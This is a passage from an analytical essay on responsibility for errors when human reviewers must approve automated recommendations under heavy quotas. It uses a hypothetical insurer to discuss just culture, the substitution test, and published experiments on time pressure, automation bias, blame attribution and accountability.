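### Refusing, slowing down and reporting

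A defender of individual blame can reply that nobody forced the reviewer to click "accept". The reviewer could have held the file, worked more slowly or told someone the job was impossible.

Some institutions make refusal easy. Many airlines have a "no fault go-around" policy, under which a pilot who breaks off a landing faces no awkward questions. On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. *Engineering a Safer World* explains that this works because the seaman can only switch to a safer option, and because there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy city airport, pilots breaking off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

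Holding an insurance claim can be risky, as breaking off a landing at a busy airport can be. If the claim is for a cancer drug, a two-week hold may hurt the patient as much as a wrongful refusal. The held file also needs to go somewhere else, because returning it to the same reviewer's queue the next morning only makes that queue longer.

In some systems, doing nothing counts as agreement. Cummings describes operators of the American Patriot missile system during the Iraq war who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Anyone who needed longer than that to understand the display lost the chance to refuse. The operators lacked training, and the displays were confusing and often wrong. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

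A reviewer who slows to 30 seconds per file will fall 220 files short of the daily 1,000 and, under the invented detection curve, still miss about 86% of the errors in the files they read. To make a real difference, they would have to miss the quota by so much that their manager could not overlook it.

Reporting the problem takes less time, but people have to believe that doing so is safe and worthwhile. Dekker tells of an anaesthetist who gave a patient more of a paralysing drug instead of the drug that reverses it. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the risk, but none had spoken out. The SabreTech mechanics had more obvious reasons to keep quiet, since they worked in what Dekker calls a world of "boss-men and sudden firings".

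A complaints procedure therefore does not prove that reviewers had a real alternative. Records of reviewers who held files or complained about the caseload, and kept their jobs and bonuses, would be much better evidence. A reviewer who stayed silent for a year has a weak excuse if speaking up risked only a bonus, and a stronger one if it would probably have led to losing their job.

Once the reviewer has reported the problem, the manager can no longer claim not to have known. A reviewer who could safely have reported it but didn't bears some responsibility for staying silent, even if they could not have caught the particular error.

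### Just culture and the substitution test

Reason describes a just culture as one whose members share an understanding of where blameless conduct ends and blameworthy conduct begins. It is meant to keep people reporting their mistakes without protecting those who behave outrageously. Investigators often apply it with some version of a decision tree that he published in 1997. The main steps are these:

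1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, a just culture offers no protection.
2. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, the investigator asks whether anyone could have followed it in practice.
3. Would a comparable peer, in the same conditions, have done the same? This is the *substitution test*. If the answer is yes, blaming the individual makes little sense.
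4. If a peer would have acted differently, had the organisation trained and selected this person properly? If it had, the person may have been negligent.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carl each spent 23 seconds on a file at the insurer and approved a wrongful refusal.

Anna opened the file, saw nothing odd and accepted the recommendation. She knowingly broke the written procedure, which required her to read every document, but nobody can do that and clear 1,000 files a day. Everyone in the office works the same way, and her colleagues would have approved the file too. Under a just culture, the investigator would excuse her and then examine the caseload.

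Ben ignored a red banner across the top of his file that flagged different diagnosis dates in two documents. The banner takes two seconds to read, so lack of time doesn't explain this. If such a banner appears on five files a day and his colleagues always hold those files, Ben fails the substitution test. The insurer can then fairly discipline him, provided that it had taught him how to hold a file and did not punish people for doing so. But if the banner appears on 400 files a day and is nearly always wrong, his colleagues have probably stopped reading it too. Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among the weaknesses that latent conditions create.

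Carl missed the error for the same reason as Anna. But when the patient complained, he added a false, backdated note saying that he had phoned the hospital. The caseload does not excuse the note, and the insurer can punish him for it without also punishing him for the missed error. The note did separate harm by making a 23-second review look thorough, which hid the effect of the caseload from anyone who checked.

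Carl's case would look different if the software refused to close any file until the reviewer ticked a box saying "I have read all the documents". Every reviewer would then make a false statement 1,000 times a day, because they could not finish on time otherwise.

The substitution test can miss bad habits shared by a whole office. If the reviewers had plenty of time but had all stopped opening attachments because nobody checked, each of them would pass. Passing shows that singling out one reviewer would be unfair, but the routine may still be indefensible. Training slides from the Centre for Innovative Human Systems list "routine non-compliance" as one of four challenges for just culture. An investigator should therefore also ask whether the reviewers could have followed a better routine in the time they had.

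The insurer could test what a peer would have done by putting an unmarked copy of Anna's file into her colleagues' queues and letting them work at their normal pace. They would not know how the case had turned out, so hindsight bias could not affect their decisions.

### Who draws the line

Dekker's main objection to just culture is that people judge culpability after the event, and no decision tree can remove the need for that judgement. Calling an action a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Suppose Anna breaks a procedure to meet a quota, and her employer issued both. An investigator who records a violation has already decided that she should have followed the procedure and missed the quota.

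He illustrates this with a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died during or soon after his operations. The surgeon testified that he had only medical students to help him operate. One could see the deaths as a crime, but also as a failure of training, staffing, or checks on doctors arriving from abroad, and each description leads to a different remedy.

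Dekker therefore thinks it matters more who draws the line than where it is drawn. A 2003 European directive bars states from taking legal action against people who report incidents, except in cases of gross negligence. But the state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so a controller considering reporting a near miss cannot be sure of being protected.

Some countries have put the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, where people understand the work. But the regulator may have contributed to an incident through poor oversight, and could then benefit from prosecuting a pilot. The insurer would have the same conflict of interest if the manager who set the quota ran Anna's disciplinary hearing. Dekker recommends that a safety department outside the chain of command handle incidents, with advice from the operator's peers. But peers have interests too, especially if they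 take the same shortcuts.

Dekker's argument is most convincing for cases like Ben's, where reasonable people could disagree about how much attention a banner deserved. It is less convincing for Carl's, because almost anyone who learned the facts would call the backdated note dishonest. Dekker accepts that judgements about negligence are possible.

### Naming the people who set the pace

People set the quotas in a system. Somebody at the insurer decided to take on 6,000 cases a day with six reviewers, and the conditions for blame apply to that person too. The operations manager could have worked out the time per case with simple arithmetic. If the manager had the authority to refuse extra work or hire staff, they also had control and an alternative. Even without a larger budget, they could have proposed selective review and been open with customers about it.

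Thompson traces several organisational disasters to identifiable people. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, many individuals had the knowledge and authority to change the practices that led to many of the errors, but the wish to save time and money apparently outweighed safety. He is equally strict with executives at the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis. Analysts there knew that some highly rated securities were almost worthless, so even if the executives did not know, their ignorance was no excuse.

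A manager and an operator can both be found responsible for the same accident. In litigation after the Cali crash, a jury held American Airlines 75% responsible and divided the rest between two companies that had supplied parts of the navigation system. *Engineering a Safer World* calls such percentages arbitrary and useless for preventing the next accident, but they show that people can assign responsibility to several parties.

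But managers also have bosses and deadlines, and Dekker points out that they may face the same impossible demands as their staff. He criticises accident classification systems that only move the blame up to the next supervisor. If the caseload grew in small steps under several managers, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict, there may be no single person who decided on 23 seconds.

Thompson proposes assigning responsibility before the next failure. Investigators should separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, and name particular people to watch for those defects and correct them or recommend changes. If these people neglect that duty and another failure results, everyone will know whom to blame. He wants new posts for this, because adding the duty to an existing manager's job can create a conflict of interest. For example, the agency that regulated oil drilling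 in the Gulf of Mexico also had to encourage it, and the government split the agency into three after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

The insurer could appoint a head of review quality who has no output target, measures how many planted errors the reviewers catch, and can cut the number of cases when they miss too many. Without the power to cut cases, the new head would be in much the same position as the reviewers, open to blame but unable to control the pace.

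## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on automated advice

The insurer could plant errors to learn how many its reviewers miss at 23 seconds a file, but it would not learn whether they miss them because they read less or because they trust the software more. Experimenters can try to separate these two causes by changing the time limit while keeping the software the same.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

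In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Participants judged 20 images unaided. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system whose predictions were very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

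The AI helped on the whole. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points unaided to 11.7 with the AI. With a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The countdown made the unaided estimates slightly worse, but it had no significant effect on accuracy when the researchers analysed both rounds together.

To measure automation bias, the researchers counted the times someone had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold when working alone and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, split evenly between those with a countdown and those without. After switching, participants with a countdown were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for those without. But errors varied widely within each group of 19, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

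The chance that a pathologist is misled by wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include all the images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. However, no group did the task twice without the AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed after two weeks anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency of a piece of information to pull a person's judgement towards it. They scored reliance on the AI as follows:

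reliance = |final − unaided| / (|final − AI| + |final − unaided|)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. One who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017).

The researchers acknowledge that the formula ignores direction. Someone who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would still score 0.25. Time pressure could therefore raise the average score just by making estimates fluctuate more. However, a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

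Two earlier papers analyse the same experiment, so they don't count as independent confirmation, but each adds a detail. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that in the cases where people switched to a wrong answer, reliance rose from 0.58 without the countdown to 0.65 with it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that participants' confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

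### Three effects that can move separately

Time pressure can lower accuracy overall, lead people to accept more wrong advice, or lead them to use advice less. Suppose the insurer's software recommends payment or refusal in 100 files and is wrong in 10 of them. These invented figures compare an unhurried reviewer with two hurried ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected | Correct decisions | Decisions that match the software |
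|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 5 | 93 | 87 |
| Hurried, accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Hurried, ignores the software and skims the file | 5 | 15 | 80 | 80 |

The hurried reviewer who accepts everything and the one who skims both accept more wrong recommendations than the unhurried reviewer. But the one who skims is not relying on the software, and agrees with it less often than when unhurried. An experimenter who counted only the wrong recommendations accepted would see automation bias in both. Telling reviewers to trust the software less would not help the one who skims, though it might help the one who accepts everything.

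### The conflicting results

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring good automation.

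Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that time pressure did not increase dependence on automated advice. In their experiment, 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 10 or 5 seconds per bag. They could see only a small part of the image at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had searched. In half the trials, software indicated whether the bag held a weapon, with 85% accuracy.

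The shorter limit cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more weapons. The drop did not differ significantly between trials with and without the software. When a bag held no weapon, people who had the software stopped searching sooner, and the time limit did not significantly change this. They seem to have checked less because they had help.

Some of the extra misses may have occurred because the experiment counted a bag as safe if time ran out. The Patriot missile system similarly treated ten seconds without a veto as consent.

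Rieger and colleagues think it made sense for participants not to rely on the software, because they were slightly more accurate without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). This is doubtful for the hurried group. On a standard measure of the ability to distinguish bags with weapons from harmless ones, the software alone scored 2.59, the unhurried group 2.81 and the hurried group 1.96. By that measure, the hurried participants would have done better to follow the software's advice every time.

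Researchers also disagree about what some of the experiments show. In 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect a luggage image. Rosbach and colleagues cite that study as a case of people relying less on automation when time was short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a sign of overreliance, because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. These descriptions could both be right, since in the table above, the reviewer who skims accepts more wrong recommendations than the unhurried one but still uses the software less.

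In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure made people perform worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They also searched less with the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. At both levels of time pressure, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done alone. If the same held in the insurer's office, the review step would lower accuracy, and the insurer would need another reason to keep it.

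In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured how often people asked for automated help while matching missiles to missions on a schedule that tightened towards the end. As the researchers expected, participants used the automation significantly more often when time was short, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. Asking for more help is a reasonable response to a deadline, and it does not show whether anyone checked the answer.

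### Accepting or rejecting advice in 25 or 12 seconds

Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports the experiment most like the insurer's review step. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting software's advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. At 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. The lower accuracy alone could mean that they accepted more bad advice, rejected more good advice, or both. Salatino and colleagues describe the result as participants detecting a smaller share of the software's errors, which suggests that they accepted more bad advice.

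Tatasciore and Loft also tested whether more transparent software, which shows more of the basis for its advice, would solve the problem. Transparency made people more accurate, but it did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that some earlier studies found no benefit from transparency, or found that it made people more inclined to agree with the software. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, particularly when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check.

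The insurer might therefore benefit from having its software explain each refusal, but the reviewer would have to read the explanation within the same 23 seconds.

### Decisions about whether to attack

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In the morally difficult ones, attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. In some trials, an AI system gave participants a recommendation after they had seen the details and before they made their final decision.

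Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers expected time pressure to change people's decisions by making them rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked.

This does not rule out greater reliance on the AI, because the percentage of attacks is a poor measure of reliance. If some recommendations favour attacking and others favour restraint, people could follow the AI far more often and still attack about as often as before. Detecting overreliance would require counting how often people followed wrong recommendations.

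Participants did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to decide to 70.8 with 4. The drop under time pressure was larger in the morally difficult scenarios, at about 3.5 points. Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But a person with four seconds to decide may feel less responsible simply because they had less control, which is close to what the argument about operators claims. The effect of time pressure is also small, at about 1% of the length of the scale.

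### Task features that may explain the disagreement

The reliability of the aid explains part of the conflict. Rice and colleagues found that when people have no time to check, following a good aid raises their accuracy and following a bad one lowers it. But overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of review. A reviewer who accepted everything the insurer's software recommended would score 98% on accuracy while catching none of the software's errors.

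The limits also differed in severity. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experimenters used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. In their own study, the group under time pressure took only 3.2 seconds on average to answer correctly, so many participants had time left over. A 5-second limit on one task can therefore be milder than a 12-second limit on another.

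People also need less advice on a task they find easy, and Rieger and colleagues describe their luggage task as not very difficult. In radiology without automated advice, doctors may be able to interpret a simple X-ray quickly with little loss of accuracy, but greater speed commonly harms the reading of complex studies with many images, according to *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on how fast radiologists should read colon scans. An insurance file with several documents to compare is more like a complex scan than a single X-ray. In a small pilot study from 2015, radiologists read at about twice their normal speed. They also worked without AI advice, so the study can show how haste affects accuracy but not whether it makes people trust a machine.

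The order in which people see the evidence and the advice may also matter. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment testing the hypothesis that time pressure would increase overreliance when people saw the AI's advice first, but not necessarily when they saw it after giving their own answer. Earlier research had found that showing the advice afterwards reduced overreliance, but it also slows people down. An insurer that hid the recommendation until reviewers had formed their own view would have to give them time to do so.

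Average results can also hide differences between people. In pilot studies for the same experiment, many participants said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If time pressure pushed each group further in its own direction, the average might hardly move. In the pathology study, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Each step up through four bands of experience went with a reliance score about 0.06 lower, roughly as much as the countdown added. Results from novices looking for knives may therefore overstate how much an experienced reviewer would defer to software, though long experience can also lead people to reject good advice.

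These features do not explain every conflicting result. Rosbach and colleagues' review of anchoring research cites one study in which time limits made it harder for people to move away from an AI's prediction of student performance, and another in which time pressure had no significant effect on how anchors influenced consumers' price judgements. Overall, the experiments give good reason to expect that a severe time limit will make unaided checking less accurate, but they do not support a general rule that hurried people trust machines more.

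### Why months of quotas are different

A reviewer working to a quota can spend less time on routine files and more on suspicious ones, but a countdown gives every case the same limit. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in real pathology comes from the number of specimens rather than from a timer on each one. Their experiment may therefore make the reviewer's position look worse than it is, because participants could not shift time between cases.

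In other respects, laboratory tasks are probably easier than real review work. In the luggage experiment, half the bags contained a weapon, the software was wrong in 15% of cases, and participants learned their score after each block of 60 bags, so they had frequent reminders to stay alert. The insurer's reviewers encounter an error in about one file in 50 and may never hear about the ones they miss. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it could reproduce little of the inattention that comes from constantly repeating similar tasks. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists such inattention among the possible causes of mistakes, alongside staff shortages and excess workload.

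*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot assistance that gave people instructions, answers, or both. In his later summary of this research, Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

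The insurer's software also gives direct answers. If Spatola's finding carries over, reviewers could become worse at catching errors even if the insurer never shortened the time per case. Spatola argues that productivity targets and lack of time add to the problem by turning scrutiny into routine acceptance. That is plausible, but a comparison of chatbot formats cannot show it, because the format could have its effect however fast people work.

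Practice might also help reviewers, since over several months they could learn which recommendations to distrust. People in the luggage experiment could learn a similar pattern, because most of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, they found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate on weapons in the usual place than on those elsewhere. Hurried reviewers who know that most errors involve dates might likewise keep catching wrong dates while missing more of everything else. If the insurer's planted errors were also mostly wrong dates, the test would not reveal the problem.

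An insurer could run a longer experiment by randomly assigning some reviewers to 300 files a day, or 78 seconds per file, leaving the others at 1,000, and planting errors of many kinds for six months. If the reviewers with 1,000 files caught fewer errors from the first week, lack of time would be the likely cause. If both groups started well and declined at the same rate, growing trust in the software or boredom would be more likely, and cutting the caseload to 300 would not be enough to prevent the decline.

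## Experiments on who is blamed and whether blame improves checking

A patient's family, a newspaper or a jury might still blame the reviewer even if an insurer's own trial proved that nobody could check a file properly in 23 seconds. Several researchers have studied such judgements by describing an accident to volunteers and asking who was responsible. Most of the accidents involve partly automated cars, whose drivers may have only seconds to correct the machine. Defenders of individual blame can argue that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their mistakes, and psychologists have tested that too.

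### Drivers told to take over at once

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers and gave each of them one of five versions of a crash. In every version, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets a situation it can't handle and alerts the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, Robyn had been watching the road throughout. In the others, Robyn had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

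Participants rated Robyn's ability to take control, and the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. These gaps were not significantly smaller when Robyn was distracted, even though participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take control. The researchers estimated that a driver rated 50 points less able would receive about 3.5 points less blame, a reduction not significantly different from zero.

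Research on automation suggests that blaming the driver is unreasonable. Drivers who supervise an automated car for long periods lose track of the traffic, sometimes without noticing, and a sudden failure doesn't leave them time to catch up. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car. Most of their participants instead wrote that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. The few who mentioned human limitations blamed the driver less.

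The experiment has a weakness. Distraction made Robyn less able to act, and distraction can itself be a fault. Someone might accept that Robyn could not have stopped the car in the last second and still blame Robyn for not watching the road before that. The researchers tried to allow for this by including daydreaming, which nobody decides to do, and participants blamed the daydreamer about as much as the driver who chose to read. But participants may have considered daydreaming careless too. The claims reviewer has a better excuse than Robyn, because a reviewer can give full attention to 1,000 files a day and still not have time to read them.

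### When the person and the machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The first driver drove, and the second monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a person or a machine. When the first driver was on a safe course and the second made the only mistake by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, whether it was a person or a machine.

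In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, the first by heading for the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. Participants in the first two studies rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility. The presence of a human seems to have lowered the machine's rating, which was 75.6 when the car drove entirely by itself and 59.5 when a human monitor also failed to act, although the machine made the same error in both cases. If the same happened in the insurer's case, adding a reviewer would take some of the blame off the software even if the reviewer never caught anything.

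The size of this effect is uncertain. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 participants, Awad and colleagues found a difference of only 2.6 points between the human and the machine.

### Fumble bias

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested Americans who were eligible for jury service. Thirty people each read 16 short reports of crashes that happened after an AI system had told the driver to take over. They marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. Other groups chose between the driver and the AI's developers, averaging 12.5, or between the driver and the company that created the AI, averaging 15.4. Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for this tendency to fault the person who receives control from a machine.

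The participants did make some allowance for lack of time. In half of the reports, the crash came within about a minute of the handover or "shortly thereafter", and in the other half it came at least ten minutes later. Averaging the published scores for each half gives 16.5 for the early crashes and 8.5 for the late ones. When the choice was between the driver and the developers, the averages were 20.3 for the early crashes and 4.6 for the late ones. The developers were blamed most, at 36.4, when heavy rain blocked the car's cameras after hours of driving and the crash came moments after the handover, but participants on average still put more of the fault on the driver.

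"Bias" seems the wrong word for some of these reports. In one, a driver who had been at the wheel for an hour hit another vehicle while changing lanes. Most people would blame that driver, and they would probably be right.

Another 35 people each read one report and said who was at fault, who caused the crash, who deserved the blame and who should be legally liable. Their answers to the four questions were much the same. This could matter in court, where a juror is supposed to treat causing harm and being liable for it as separate questions. But with so few participants, only a large difference between the answers was likely to show.

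#### The judge and the bail recommendation

Avery's bail experiment comes closer to the claims reviewer's situation. In the story, an AI system recommends how much bail a defendant should pay. The judge must review every case and may treat the recommendation as only one factor, but judges in this jurisdiction almost never depart from it. For a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, the AI recommends $40,000, though $5,000 would arguably be more standard. The judge sets bail at $40,000, the man can't pay, and he spends significant time in jail before the charges are dismissed. Researchers who audit the case conclude that racial bias may explain the amount.

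Half of the 130 participants read this version, and the other half read one in which a human expert gave the same advice. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault and 50 meant equal fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the use of a machine shifted blame onto the judge. The shift was fairly small, and participants still put a good deal of the fault on the AI.

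Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of moral choice to blame, and that when the adviser is a machine, they find only the judge. Participants rated the AI far lower than the judge on moral capacity (17.6 against 63.4), and the higher they rated someone, the more fault they tended to assign. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because Avery measured participants' views of moral capacity and didn't experimentally vary them.

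In a final experiment with 80 people, half also read a text about research on automation. Their average was 49.4, an almost equal division of fault between the judge and the AI, compared with 38.3 for those who did not read it. Avery presents this as a possible benefit of educating jurors. But the text also included a strong excuse specific to this case, that the judge had no way of discovering at the time of the decision whether the AI was right.

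The claims reviewer still has some hope given this result. The people who read about Robyn worked out that a distracted driver was less able to act, but made no allowance for it. Avery's participants made an allowance once the text stated how little the judge could have done. A lawyer defending the reviewer would therefore be wise to tell the jury about the 1,000 files, and perhaps to show them how much of one file they can read in 23 seconds.

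### Judging an approval after the harm

All the participants in the crash and bail experiments knew that something had gone wrong. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome can distort judgement. He gave participants a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some read only the account. Others were also told that one of the four outcomes had happened, and different groups were told different outcomes. Those told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than those who had read only the account did. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove the effect.

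Suppose two documents in an insurance file give different diagnosis dates, and the patient later dies because the reviewer approved a refusal. An investigator who already knows this will go straight to the dates and see the conflict in seconds. The investigator will then find it hard to imagine being a reviewer who had no particular reason to compare them.

The test suggested for Anna's file, in which the insurer puts unmarked copies into her colleagues' queues, could also measure the effect of hindsight. The insurer could tell a second group what happened to the patient and ask them to predict what share of the first group noticed the error. If 10% noticed it and the second group predicted 60%, the gap would show how far hindsight had misled them. The experiments on blame cannot separate this effect from other reasons for blaming the operator, because they had no version in which the same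 conduct turned out well.

Doctors who use AI face a related problem when they disagree with it. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened the effect. Reviewers who expect jurors to think this way have a reason to accept the software's recommendations, because a mistake looks worse when the software had recommended otherwise.

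### How far volunteers resemble jurors

Reading a few paragraphs online is very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear witnesses from both sides and then argue the case. Avery suggests that this discussion could strengthen jurors' bias, since groups sometimes reach more extreme positions than their members first held. Avery's participants were all Americans. Both Avery and Beckers and colleagues recruited through the website Prolific, and Beckers and colleagues' participants had a median age of 25. More than three-quarters of those participants had never or rarely driven a partly automated car, so their views may change as such cars become common.

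The list of people participants could blame matters more for the argument about review time. It included a driver, a car, a judge, a developer or a manufacturer, but neither Avery nor Beckers and colleagues let participants blame the manager who had decided how fast the operator must work. An experimenter could add the insurer's operations manager to the list, and tell half of the participants that the reviewer had eight minutes for the file and the other half that the reviewer had 23 seconds. If the second group blamed the reviewer less and the manager more than the first group did, people would be fairer to hurried operators than the car experiments suggest.

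### Whether accountability makes people check

An employer might accept that the public blames operators too readily and still want to hold them accountable to keep them alert. Operators' checking could certainly improve. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to report six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the experimenter had told them that the gauges and map were always right.

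*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) then tested whether holding people accountable for their work would reduce such errors. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This is good evidence for the employer's case, because the experimenters imposed the accountability instead of asking who felt accountable. What the participants were accountable for also made a difference. The claims reviewers are accountable mainly for the number of files they clear, which gives them no similar reason to look for errors.

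Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. Feeling accountable may have made people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, threatening a careless reviewer with blame will not help much.

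Alternatively, the pilots may already have felt so responsible for their flights that the experimenters' instructions added nothing. If so, an employer would gain more from holding new or indifferent staff accountable than from doing the same with staff who already care about the work.

Mosier and colleagues also found that the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there when they described their decisions afterwards. A reviewer who says after a failure that the file looked consistent may be sincere but mistaken. Asking people to justify their decisions could therefore produce convincing accounts of checks that never took place.

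### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Employers can hold people accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached a decision (process accountability). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability did more to improve people's judgement. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage careful, open-minded thought when people learn of it before making up their minds. It also helps if the audience they answer to is well informed, cares about accuracy and about how they reasoned, and has views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it.

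Reviewers at the insurer know that their manager wants 1,000 files closed a day, so having to justify themselves to that manager could make them more willing to accept the software's recommendations. Reporting to a doctor who re-examines a random sample of their files, without knowing what the software recommended, would come much closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

Outcome accountability suits this job poorly. Each reviewer approves about 18 wrong outputs a day, and luck largely determines which of those outputs harms a patient and reaches a newspaper. Punishing the reviewer who approved that output teaches the others little about what to do differently.

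But process accountability does not always work better. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it improved judgement on simple tasks, in which each piece of information counts separately, but not on more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one piece depends on another. Insurance files are often complex in this way. A diagnosis date may look normal until someone compares it with the date the policy began.

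### What accountability can do in 23 seconds

In Skitka's flight task, the gauges and the map were on the same screen as the automated aid, so participants could verify an instruction with a glance, and greater effort could quickly reduce errors. A claims reviewer needs about eight minutes to verify a refusal. None of these experiments on automation and accountability also varied the time limit, so they can't show whether accountability still reduces errors when there is too little time for a proper check. Wilkins remarks in a thesis that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

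The invented detection curve for the insurer's reviewers gives a rough estimate of how much accountability could help. If it made them search one and a half times as effectively, which is a generous assumption, their detection rate would rise from 53% to 66% at 117 seconds per file and from 9.5% to 13.9% at 23.4 seconds. At the shorter time, they would catch about 17 of the day's 120 errors instead of 11 and miss about 103. Opening the file takes up much of the 23 seconds, and concentrating harder in the time left cannot make up for documents they never reach.

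The reviewers would miss the quota if they spent longer on each file, so a manager who punished both missed errors and unfinished files would leave them no way to avoid punishment.

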